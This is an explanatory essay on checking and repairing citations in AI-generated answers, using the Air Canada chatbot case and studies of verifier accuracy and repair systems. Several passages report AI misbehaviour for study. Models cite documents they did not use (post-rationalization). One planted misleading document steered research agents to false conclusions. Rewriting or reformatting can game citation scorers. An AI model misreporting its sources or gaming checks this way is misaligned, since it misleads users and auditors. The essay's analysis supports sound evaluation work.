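Partial support causes much of the disagreement between people and models. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o and the human judge both chose partial support for only 11.9% of pairs, and the human chose a different label for about two-thirds of the pairs that GPT-4o labeled partial. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and labeled the whole sentence fully supported. Splitting the sentence into single claims should help.

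**Numbers** raise questions of precision and arithmetic. A page that gives 1000.3 supports an answer of 1000 in some contexts but not in others. About 10% of the debatable cases in *Verifying the Verifiers* were of this kind. One claim in *AttributionBench* is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The source says that, by 2026, the team will have last reached the finals 24 years earlier. GPT-3.5 misread the source as giving 1994 and rejected the claim. Li and colleagues think the extract can't establish the date, so they say the annotator was wrong to accept the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator had a good case.

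**Conditions and exceptions** can be far from the sentence they limit. In an example from *MiniCheck*, an answer says that airlines blame flight delays on weather and labour problems, but experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather explanation and rejects only the labour one, so the answer is half wrong. To catch the error, a verifier has to connect remarks from different speakers. *CompareDR* therefore tells its model to preserve every condition, date and denominator in a claim.

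**Claims that need several pages** often fail the check if the verifier reads the pages one at a time. *CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) tested this with answers that drew on two documents. For example, the claim that Liuzhou had more people than Liaoyang in 2010 needs a separate document for each city's population. TRUE, the entailment classifier used for ALCE, accepted 92% of supported sentences when it read the documents together. When it read them separately, it accepted only 39% of the correct citations. The 92% may overstate TRUE's accuracy, because the researchers had used TRUE to choose the answers for the test.

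Joining the pages solves that problem, but small verifiers are particularly weak at combining evidence. On CoverBench, a set of complex claims that includes financial tables, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 59.3% for MiniCheck and 75.1% for o1. When they trained another small model on examples that required several steps of reasoning, its score rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

### What the error rates mean for one answer

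Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 claims and 110 of them are unsupported, the same 11% rate as in the AI Overviews audit. Suppose also that a verifier catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | 99 | 11 (misses) | 110 |
| Supported claims | 89 (false alarms) | 801 | 890 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

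The check is useful because only 1.4% of the claims that pass it are unsupported, compared with 11% of all claims. But almost half of the claims it flags are actually supported. This happens even though the verifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim, because there are eight times as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

An answer with 20 claims would have on average 2.2 unsupported claims, of which the verifier would catch about 2. It would also raise 1.8 false alarms. If each claim's support and each verdict are independent of the others, the chances for one answer are:

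- At least one unsupported claim before the check: 1 − 0.89²⁰ = 90%
- At least one miss that reaches the user: 1 − 0.989²⁰ = 20%
- At least one false alarm: 1 − 0.911²⁰ = 84%
- At least one flag of either kind: 1 − 0.812²⁰ = 98%

An operator that held back every answer with a flagged claim would therefore deliver almost nothing, so it has to deal with individual claims instead. The independence assumption probably exaggerates all four figures, because bad claims cluster in certain answers and a verifier that misreads one page is likely to misjudge several claims about it.

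The published tests suggest that 90% and 10% may be optimistic. The next table applies their measured rates to the same 1,000 claims.

| Verifier and type of text | Caught, of 110 | Misses | False alarms, of 890 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed rates | 99 | 11 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, research report | 95 | 15 | 163 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, research report | 107 | 3 | 418 |
| HallOumi, medical answers | 100 | 10 | 213 |
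| GPT-5, wrong pages in court opinions, page-grounded prompt | 76 | 34 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same test | 57 | 53 | 45 |

The last two rows assume that every unsupported claim cites the wrong page of the right case, which is much harder to detect than the usual mix of errors. Newer models may also do better than any of these. Still, most of these verifiers would flag more supported claims than unsupported ones.

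In the assumed case, a second verifier could recheck only the 188 flagged claims. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would clear 80 of the 89 false alarms but also wrongly clear about 10 of the 99 correct flags, raising the misses from 11 to about 21. Real models are unlikely to be that independent. When Thakur and colleagues gave their disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B, its judgments matched GPT-4o's far more often than the human judges', so a second model may well repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

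## What a passed check does not show

Even an error-free verifier would pass some bad answers, because a citation check only compares claims with the pages they cite. Huang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for research reports because it treats support from one text as support from scientific consensus, when the cited page may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The check also ignores claims that have no citation.

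*Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit of health questions, also used GPT-4.1 to grade each AI Overview against physicians' criteria for the question. Overviews whose statements had more support from their cited pages scored no better for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews with no links earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with links earned 39.2%.

This result is weaker than it looks, because 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, which has little to do with whether the remaining statements match their sources. HallOumi's many false alarms could also obscure a modest relationship, and the researchers found a small one on short questions (0.06). Still, an operator shouldn't treat a high support rate as evidence that its medical answers are good.

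Defenders of citation checking can reply that it is much harder to test whether a claim is true than whether the cited page supports it. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. They mixed in 143 claims with known answers, 120 of which had planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have misjudged at least a quarter of the planted errors.

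The team's own verifier searches the web for each claim and reads the documents it finds. With GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim, or about $14 for the 12 claims in a median AI Overview. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Newer models should be more accurate and cost less, but repeated searching would still be slow for a chatbot.

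How often a supported claim is false also depends on the subject. An airline decides its own refund policy, so a claim that matches its policy page will rarely be false. A page saying that a treatment works is only evidence that it does. The objection that a supported claim may still be false therefore seems strong for research reports and medical answers, and fairly weak for customer service.

### The page is wrong or out of date

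The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision on Air Canada contains two totals that don't match their parts.

| | Amounts in the decision | Correct total | Total in the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tickets at full fare | $794.98 + $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced fare | $380 + $62.12 in charges + $22.11 in tax | $464.23 | $474.23 |

The correct totals come from adding the amounts Rivers listed, not from a finding by any court. Each error cost Moffatt $10. With both errors corrected, the two reduced fares total $969.48 and the damages are $670.88 instead of $650.88. Rivers also changed Moffatt's estimate of the difference from $880.36 to $870.36, although the first figure was right ($1,640.36 minus two fares of $380).

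A citation check would pass a claim that Moffatt paid $1,630.36, or that the reduced fare to Toronto came to $474.23, because both figures are in the decision. If an assistant added up the fares and wrote $1,640.36, the check might even flag that figure because the decision gives the total as $1,630.36, even though a total that a reader can work out from the page normally counts as supported.

Redoing the arithmetic would catch the tribunal's errors, but checking the date or publisher wouldn't, because the decision is the official source on the case. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data using a program that solves logical and numerical constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. To catch the tribunal's errors, a program would have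 to find the parts of each total on the page and add them again, even if the claim mentions only the total.

Other pages were correct when written but are now out of date. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for how many countries recognize same-sex marriage, which returned pages with totals of 35, 37 and 38. Each page supports a claim that repeats its number. A date check compares the page's age with how quickly the fact changes. An old page is fine for the date the *Titanic* sailed, but not for a count that keeps rising.

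A check on source authority looks at who published the page and how. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores cited pages on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. Human reviewers can be more specific. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), one reviewer rejected a news article because the site openly used AI to write its articles, seemed to have a single author, and had already had to correct false statements in the article. Software that scored only the domain name would miss most of that.

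Authority checks can screen out weak sources, but *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) argues that a page can be recent, clearly written and from an authoritative site without being reliable. In the health audit, scores on two standard sets of website-quality criteria barely correlated with the overviews' accuracy and completeness (−0.05 and 0.10).

### Two official pages disagree

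An answer can pass the check even when another page contradicts it. Suppose an airline's policy page excludes refund requests after travel, but an old help page on the same site still allows them. An answer that promises the refund and links to the help page passes. If the answer links to both pages, a check that stops at the first supporting page still misses the conflict. The audit by Xu and colleagues labeled such conflicts "ambiguous", but only when they were between pages that the same overview cited.

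Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the pages differ.

| Reason | Example | What the answer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both can be right | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Present the different views neutrally |
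| Some pages are outdated | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage | Use the latest information |
| A page is wrong | A page that gives the last day of a TV season as its release date | Ignore that page |

They also found that search extracts can make pages seem to conflict when they don't. Extracts about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

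Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether software can identify the reason for a conflict, using 406 of the same team's questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, answering 70.0% correctly, and took about two seconds and less than half a cent per question. That is fast and cheap enough to run before delivery, but it is wrong almost a third of the time. The best of 11 "decision models", which choose from fixed options instead of writing text, reached 67.0%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on these models' choices, so the models presumably recognized outdated pages from the text.

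Some systems deal with contradictions between retrieved pages before writing an answer. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes software that detects and classifies these contradictions, then tries to resolve them. But if an airline has two conflicting refund pages, no classifier can determine which is right. The airline has to compare them and correct one.

### The answer leaves out a condition

Air Canada's chatbot could have misled Moffatt without saying anything false. If its reply had ended after the first sentence, about reduced fares following a death in the family, it would have passed the check. A customer might still have bought a full-price ticket, expecting to claim the discount later. *Beware of deception* (2023) has a similar example, a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a 2023 census. The claim omits that the government would provide them.

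These claims should fail a strict reading of the "according to" standard because they leave out important context. But a verifier that receives one short fact at a time can easily approve it without checking for missing context. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal methods too, because a logically sound claim can mislead readers who infer more from it than the evidence supports.

In the health audit, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Part of the gap may be due to length, because the physicians wrote their criteria for slightly longer answers. But a missing warning sign can matter more to a patient than a small error in the text.

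A test for omitted conditions should start from the cited page. A model could list every deadline, exception and eligibility rule there that bears on the claim, then judge whether knowing each one would change what a reader does. The second step is necessary because every short answer leaves something out. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) uses a related idea to detect misinformation. Its software writes out the missing fact and compares it with the article.

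It is unclear how well this would work in a citation check. *RCMN* (2026) found that models were much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when the answer depended on omitted information. Those models had only the claim and some context, whereas a citation checker also has the page. Omissions may be easier to fix than to find. In a study of news previews, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background was the main cause of misleading previews, and that restoring it often corrected them without extensive rewriting.

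### The sentences are supported but the conclusion is not

An answer might state that an airline offers bereavement fares and that customers can request refunds online, then conclude that someone who has already flown can get the fare difference refunded. The airline's pages could support both statements and still rule out that refund. *ReportLogic* (2026) found a similar problem in research reports. One report listed plausible factors and concluded that market demand would increase, but omitted the reasoning connecting the two.

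A checker can catch this if it tests the conclusion as another claim, even though the conclusion has no link. A conclusion that the answer only implies is harder to catch. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If the outing comes first in the retelling, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although every event did happen.

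Zheng and colleagues had a model rearrange the events in 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes, then tested whether verifiers could tell the rearranged versions from the originals. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, *FActScore*, which checks atomic facts separately, scored 50.5. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2 when it compared the whole summary with the source. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the order of events, beat the fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and current ones may detect more. But any checker that splits an answer into facts should also check the answer as a whole.

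### The false claim has no link

The refund promise in the Air Canada case had no link of its own. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were uncited factual claims.

Sometimes the claim that answers the user's question is the one without a citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations for the word "novel" and for the title, but none for "three months". A check limited to cited text could confirm that *The Choice* is a novel without testing whether the coma lasts three months.

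If no linked page mentions an uncited claim, the checker has to run a new search. *CompareDR* limits this work by verifying only claims that could change its judgment of a report. It checks their links first, then runs a limited search if the links aren't enough.

### The page was chosen because it agrees

One of Cattan and colleagues' pages on fasting and diabetes describes small studies in which patients lost weight and needed less insulin. Another advises people with diabetes not to fast. An assistant could write that fasting is beneficial, look for a page that agrees, link to the first page, and pass the check.

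Readers interviewed for *Stepping into the Margins* (2026), a study of AI-generated footnotes, worried that sources chosen by AI could lead them into an echo chamber. This worry has some basis, since an earlier audit cited in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) found that research agents often gave one-sided, overconfident answers to debate questions.

To address this, the checker can also search for pages that contradict the claim. For the fasting claim, it could look for the risks of fasting and medical advice against it, and flag the claim if sources of similar quality disagree. It has to weigh quality because someone on the web disputes almost everything, and one unreliable page is no reason to hedge a settled fact. The extra search adds time and cost, so it makes most sense for medical, financial and disputed claims.

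### Correct citations and faithful citations

A page that the assistant found after deciding what to write may support the claim, but it isn't where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the claim. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite.

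They looked for this in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations:

1. The model answered questions from real users with five Wikipedia passages in front of it, and cited the passages it claimed to have used.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase into a passage that didn't support the claim. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
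3. The model answered again. If the phrase reappeared, they recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the altered passage for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant, but not cited the first time | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited the first time for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |

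Wallat and colleagues summarize this in their abstract as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure covers only relevant passages in which they had planted a phrase, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes 226 cases in which the second answer no longer contained the phrase. Counting those as not citing the altered passage lowers the figure to 39%.

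Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, four planted words moved the citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from an article about Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon. The rates may be lower than for Command R+ partly because Qwen had to choose one citation per sentence, while Command R+ could add the altered passage to those it already cited.

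Neither experiment proves that the model answered from memory. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not review the cases by hand. Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+ the altered passage alone, and it reproduced the original statement in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. This suggests that the planted words seldom supplied the claim, but the answers were also unstable, since the model reproduced the statement less than half the time even with passages it had originally cited.

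### Who needs a faithful citation

If an airline's policy page is correct and supports the answer, a customer asking about a refund has little reason to care about faithfulness, that is, whether the model took the rule from the page or remembered it. Relying on memory becomes a problem when the airline changes its policy, but checking the citation against the live page would catch the outdated answer. Wallat and colleagues worry that people will trust an answer because it cites a credible source that the model never used. That concern is reasonable for unchecked citations, but much smaller once a checker has compared the page with the claim.

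An auditor needs to know how the assistant produced the answer. A company investigating an error has to decide whether to fix a document, the search or the model, and a hospital may have to show that advice came from its approved guidelines. A citation can mislead both if the assistant did not rely on the cited page, even when that page supports the claim. The finished answer is little help in finding this out. *From Fluent to Verifiable* notes that readers of an AI-written research report cannot reconstruct which passages influenced which claims.

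Training a model to give more accurate answers doesn't necessarily make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful than the original, and one was slightly worse.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model could list "model memory" as a source when it hasn't used a document. An accurate label would be useful, but a model that misreports its use of documents might also misreport its use of memory.

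A more direct test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. An airline could change a deadline from 90 days to 60 in a private copy of its policy page, give the chatbot that copy and ask again. If the chatbot still answers 90 days and cites the page, the answer came from memory or another document.

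## What to do with a claim that fails

When a claim fails the check against its cited page, the software has to change the claim, change the citation, or leave the claim out. It also has to allow for the verifier being wrong, because a repair can turn a correct sentence into a false one.

### Six possible actions

| Action | Works best when | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point the citation to a better source | The claim is true and another page supports it | A made-up claim gets a more convincing link |
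| Rewrite the claim | The cited page has the correct information | The new wording adds an error |
| Delete the claim | No source supports it and the answer works without it | The answer loses something true |
| Flag the claim | It matters, but the evidence is incomplete | Readers ignore the flag |
| Withhold the answer | A mistake would be costly and there is no safe repair | A false alarm leaves the user with nothing |
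| Pass the user to a person | The case needs judgment or authority | Delay and cost |

In the Air Canada case, the policy page contradicted the promise of a refund after travel, so the software should have rewritten the promise to match the page, ideally using the airline's own wording. Looking for another source would be a mistake, because it might turn up an old help page that still allows such refunds. Deleting the promise isn't enough, because the remaining sentence about bereavement fares could still mislead. Flagging the claim makes little sense when the airline can look up its own policy.

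When the policy doesn't clearly cover a case, such as Moffatt's application between two flights, it makes sense to withhold the answer and hand the question to an employee. But the employee needs to have the policy page open, since Moffatt's call to the airline didn't clear up the mistake.

A long research report is different, because withholding a hundred claims over one bad citation would waste most of the work. The software can first look for a better source and, if it finds none, narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. If neither works, it can delete a minor claim and flag an important one. It should then recheck any conclusion that relied on a claim it changed. When most of the citations fail, redoing the research is probably easier than repairing the report sentence by sentence.

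### Changing the citation: CiteFix

Often a claim fails only because it cites the wrong document. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes ways to repair citations in a RAG product at Amazon. For one of the four models audited, about 80% of the unverifiable facts were in a document that the search had retrieved, but the model had cited a different one. The share for the other three models ranged from 67% to 91%.

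CiteFix works in three steps:

1. It splits the answer at its citations, so that each piece of text ends with the citations meant to support it.
2. It scores every retrieved document against each piece.
3. It replaces the piece's citations with the same number of top-scoring documents.

The simplest score counts shared words. A second version also gives some weight to how relevant the document is to the user's question:

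score = 0.8 × (word match) + 0.2 × (relevance to the question)

| Scoring method | Change in facts correctly cited | Delay per piece (90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and relevance | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| Similarity of meaning, standard model | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
| Similarity of meaning, model trained on the product's documents | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
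| A language model picks the document | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

(A sixth method, which reads the model's internal attention, got only a toy experiment.)

The changes are relative to a starting score that isn't in the paper, and each row comes from 50 questions, so the small differences may be due to chance. The methods that take little compute did surprisingly well, but matching on shared words and relevance made a newer model's citations worse, presumably because it replaced some that were already right.

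CiteFix also always picks the best document available, even when none supports the claim. A fabricated claim therefore keeps a link, perhaps a more plausible one than before. Word matching would probably pair the false refund promise with the bereavement policy, since they share most of their vocabulary. So any new citation needs a support check, including one that replaces a dead link found by a tool like urlhealth.

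*citecheck* (Lee, 2026) describes a more cautious tool for reports with a bibliography. The tool compares each reference with scholarly databases such as Crossref and PubMed, then proposes corrections, with diagnostics on whether each replacement is safe. It does not test whether the cited work supports the claim. Proposed corrections suit a report better than a live chat because the report's author has time to review them.

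### Rewriting the claim: RARR

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searches for evidence after the model has written its answer, then edits the answer to agree with that evidence. One example is a passage claiming that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes.

1. A language model writes questions that cover the passage, such as how often nostrils switch.
2. The software searches Google for each question, retrieves five pages and selects the most relevant four-sentence extract.
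3. The model compares the answer in the passage with the answer in the extract, which gives about two hours.
4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and changes as little as possible, here "45 minutes" to "2 hours". The software rejects large edits.
5. The software attaches up to five extracts as evidence.

Searching with a question can turn up evidence that searching with the claim itself misses. When the researchers searched with the sentence that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that supported the claim. When they searched with "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that put South Carolina ahead.

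An editor could get a perfect score for support by replacing the draft with a copy of any page it retrieved, so Gao, Dai and colleagues also measure preservation. This score is zero if the edit changes the intent of the text, and otherwise it is higher the less the wording changes. The results below compare their editor with an earlier one, EFEC, on factual answers written by Google's PaLM.

| | Sentences with full support, before and after | Edits that kept the intent | Preservation score (out of 100) |
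| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1 |
| EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4 |

EFEC looks better on support alone, but it often did this by cutting the passage down to one sentence.

Deleting claims can also inflate citation precision. Suppose an answer has ten cited claims and eight are supported. Software that deletes everything except one supported claim raises precision from 80% to 100%, but keeps only one of the eight supported claims. A repair system's precision therefore means little without the share of supported claims it kept.

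More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR edited them, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. The researchers recommend showing readers which parts remain unsupported. RARR also made some bad edits. It changed the network that first aired a 1980s police drama from NBC to MeTV, which only shows the reruns. In another answer, it corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. RARR used PaLM, a very old model, and current models should make fewer mistakes like these.

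Bad evidence remains a problem for newer systems. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted a single misleading document among the sources available to research agents. The share of reports that adopted its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. A second agent then checked the finished reports, keeping supported claims, correcting contradicted ones, and qualifying or removing the rest. This lowered the share, but some reports still adopted the false conclusion, probably because the second agent ran on the same model and could retrieve the same false document.

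### Answering again from the cited sources: CaLM

*Contrasting Large and Small Language Models to Verify Grounded Generation* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CaLM, which tests the whole answer at once. A large model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites some of them. A smaller model then answers the same question from the cited passages alone. The smaller model has less stored knowledge and depends more on the passages, so poor citations should make its answer worse.

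If the two answers share enough two-word sequences, the software accepts the first one. Otherwise it keeps the statements that match, adds new passages from the search and has the large model try again. After four attempts it delivers the last draft, even if that draft didn't pass.

The average of the answer and citation scores rose by 1.5 to 7 points, but the gain in citation scores varied a lot. On the ELI5 questions from Reddit, citation precision rose from 35% to 46% with one large model but only from 45% to 47% with another. Both models can also make the same mistake.

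Counting shared word pairs is a crude way to compare answers and seems particularly unsafe for policies. "Customers who have finished travelling can apply" and "Customers who have finished travelling cannot apply" share four of their six word pairs. That overlap of 0.67 would pass both thresholds Hsu and colleagues used, 0.25 and 0.5.

### Keep, move or remove: AtomCite

*AtomCite* combines changing the citation with deleting the claim. It works on long documents such as forms, letters and reports, so a "cited page" here is a numbered page in a document. The system has five stages:

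1. **Parse.** Software extracts each claim and the page number attached to it.
2. **Evidence.** It collects the cited page and up to two pages on either side, each as an image and as text from character recognition (OCR).
3. **Ground.** One model call compares the claim with the page's text, and another compares it with the image. If the claim fails, the system looks for support on the neighbouring pages.
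4. **Synthesize.** The system merges the two results. If one channel finds support and the other finds the claim false, it marks the claim inconsistent. In milder disagreements, the image decides.
5. **Correct.** It keeps a claim that the cited page supports. If only a neighbouring page supports the claim, it changes the page number. It removes a claim that it can't verify on any of these pages, and keeps an inconsistent one with a flag.

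The verdict depends only on the cited page. A system can use neighbouring pages to suggest a new page number, but not to count the original citation as correct. Otherwise, it could pass a wrong citation because the right information was on a nearby page.

The image channel matters because OCR loses stamps, handwriting and table layout. In one case, a nutrition table supported a claim about safflower oil's fat content, but the extracted text had lost the columns. With Gemini, the full system recognised 90.4% of correctly cited claims, compared with 72.6% for the best text-only version.

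Overall, AtomCite judged about 93% of citations correctly with each of three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Before any repairs, citation precision on the same test was 34.3%. The table shows the results of AtomCite's repairs alongside those of adapted versions of CiteFix and RARR.

| System | Precision after repair | Correct claims kept | Errors it acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
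| AtomCite (Gemini) | 89.9% | 91.8% | 95.4% |
| AtomCite (Claude) | 87.7% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| AtomCite (GPT) | 87.0% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| CiteFix | 50.3% | 100% | 54.9% |
| RARR | 36.8% | 94.0% | 15.7% |

CiteFix can't delete anything, so it kept every correct claim but also left the fabricated ones in place. RARR did badly partly because the researchers gave it the text of the cited page instead of letting it search. It also couldn't correct page numbers, because it only edits text. The comparison shows that moving citations and removing claims are both necessary, but it isn't a fair test of RARR at its original task.

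The starting point is also artificially low because the researchers built the test to contain many errors. Of its 928 claims, 318 had correct citations, 362 cited the wrong page, 113 were only partly supported, 82 were fabricated and 53 had an altered value. An assistant whose citations are already 89% correct can improve by at most 11 percentage points.

Such an assistant also has more correct claims to lose. If AtomCite performed as well as it did with Gemini, then on 1,000 claims with 110 errors it would act on 105 of the errors, but it would also move or remove 73 of the 890 correct claims. About 41% of the claims it moved or removed would have been correct already.

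The figure for correct claims kept covers only claims whose citations were right to begin with, so it leaves out some true claims. In 111 of the 362 wrong-page cases, the right page was more than two pages away, so the policy would normally delete a true claim. With Gemini, the system moved the citation to the right page in only about 48% of the 362 cases. A wider search doesn't solve this. In a variant of the system, going from one page on each side to five lowered precision after repair from 91.8% to 86.9%, as more of the wrong pages looked plausible.

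The researchers advise keeping a person involved in removals when the stakes are high. They also warn that a new page number can make a fabricated claim look well sourced. The cost is about 2.4 cents per claim, or 29 cents for an answer with 12 claims.

### Bad labels can reverse the ranking

*AtomCite* also tests verifiers on errors that models made on their own. Six models answered questions with page citations, and a program labelled a citation wrong if its page wasn't on a list of pages known to contain the answer. This gave 2,468 apparent errors. Two people then judged, without seeing any verdicts, all 914 cases in which at least one verifier disagreed with the label. They found that the cited page did support the claim in 450 of them. They disagreed with each other on another 109, which the researchers dropped.

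| | Errors caught, automatic labels | Errors caught, after the audit | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtomCite | 79–82% | 97–99% | 5–12% |
| Text-only version | 89–90% | Over 99% | 44–49% |

Under the automatic labels, the text-only version looked better than AtomCite. It had rejected many good citations because it couldn't read the evidence, and the faulty labels counted those rejections as correct. After the audit, AtomCite was ahead on overall accuracy, about 97% to 91%. An operator choosing a repair system from automatic scores alone could easily have picked the text-only version, which would delete almost half of these supported claims.

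The two people checked only 50 of the remaining 1,554 cases and found no mistakes in those 50. These natural errors were harder to repair than to detect. Only 51% to 59% of the new page numbers were on the list of correct pages, but the list is incomplete, so the true share may be higher.

### Reviewing only the weak drafts

Checking and repairing every draft takes time, so some systems do it only when a draft shows signs of problems. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles from supplied evidence. The same model makes a second pass only if the draft has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two sources, or contains a substantial factual sentence with no citation. The model can then rewrite a sentence, change its citation or remove it. The software discards the revision if it is too short or too long, or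 has no citations.

A separate entailment model then adds a citation to an uncited sentence if it finds supporting evidence, and removes redundant citations from sentences that have several. Citation precision rose to 34% from the shared-task baseline of 22%, and recall rose to 34% from 24%. But the articles matched the professional fact-checkers' articles less well than the baseline's did, scoring 0.245 against 0.298. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their system cites evidence for individual sentences but doesn't fully reproduce the argument that leads to the verdict.

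The triggers count a draft's citations, which is easy to do but doesn't show whether they are right. A draft with three citations to the wrong pages would skip the review. The entailment step wouldn't necessarily catch them either, because it doesn't test a sentence's only citation if the link belongs to the supplied sources. Skipping the review might be acceptable for a low-stakes summary. For a refund answer, the subject should trigger the review, so that any mention of money, eligibility or deadlines gets a full check.

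### Rewriting until the verifier passes

Having the model rewrite a failed claim and checking it again increases the chance that an unsupported version passes by mistake. If a verifier wrongly passes 10% of unsupported claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five unsupported versions is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, also account for rewrites that spoil good text. Let Q be the share of drafts that are right, α the chance that a rewrite fixes a bad one, and β the chance that it damages a good one. After one round of rewriting, the share becomes

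Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Rewriting raises the share of supported claims, Q, only while Q is below α / (α + β), where α is the chance that a rewrite fixes an unsupported claim and β is the chance that it breaks a supported one. If α is 60% and β is 10%, the limit is about 86%. Rewriting every claim in a set where 89% are supported would then lower the share to 87%. Rewriting only the flagged claims makes more sense. If 47% of those are supported, one round raises the share among them to 74%.

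Their method uses repeated verifier votes to estimate how likely the current draft is to be right, and stops when another rewrite would probably do harm. In a stress test on school maths problems, its final answers were correct 60.6 percentage points more often than when the draft was always rewritten five times, and it averaged 0.72 rewrites. When the verifier is too unreliable for this estimate, a fallback keeps the current draft unless a new one beats it by a clear margin. They tested plans, maths and code, so the benefit for citations could be much smaller. *AgentV-RL* (2026), also on maths, found that most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds. One or two attempts therefore seems a reasonable limit, after which the software should delete the claim, flag it, or hand it to a person.

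A rewritten claim can also pass the check without being useful. "Refunds may be available in some circumstances" is hard to contradict, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether to buy the ticket. To catch this, the operator can compare the final version with the user's question and the original draft, preferably using a different verifier from the one that guided the rewriting.

Software can even raise a citation score without changing the claims. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in the same shared task as SourceMinds, includes a clean-up step that fixes citation formatting and adds missing citations so that the automatic scorer counts them. The paper acknowledges that this step doesn't check whether the sources support the claims. That is harmless in a competition with known rules, but an operator that judged its assistant by such a score would see the score rise without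 any improvement for its users.

### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a check produces no verdict because a page doesn't load, the verifier times out or its output is unreadable. A system that delivers the answer anyway "fails open", and one that blocks it "fails closed". CaLM fails open when it runs out of attempts.

Failing closed is the better choice for a refund promise. The chatbot can still help the customer by showing the relevant part of the policy page or handing over to an employee. For a research report, blocking the whole report would be excessive, because a report with many links will often have at least one connection error. A better approach is to deliver the report and mark the claims that the software couldn't check. These claims should have a different label from claims that failed, because readers should respond differently to "we couldn't open this page" and "this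 page doesn't support the claim".

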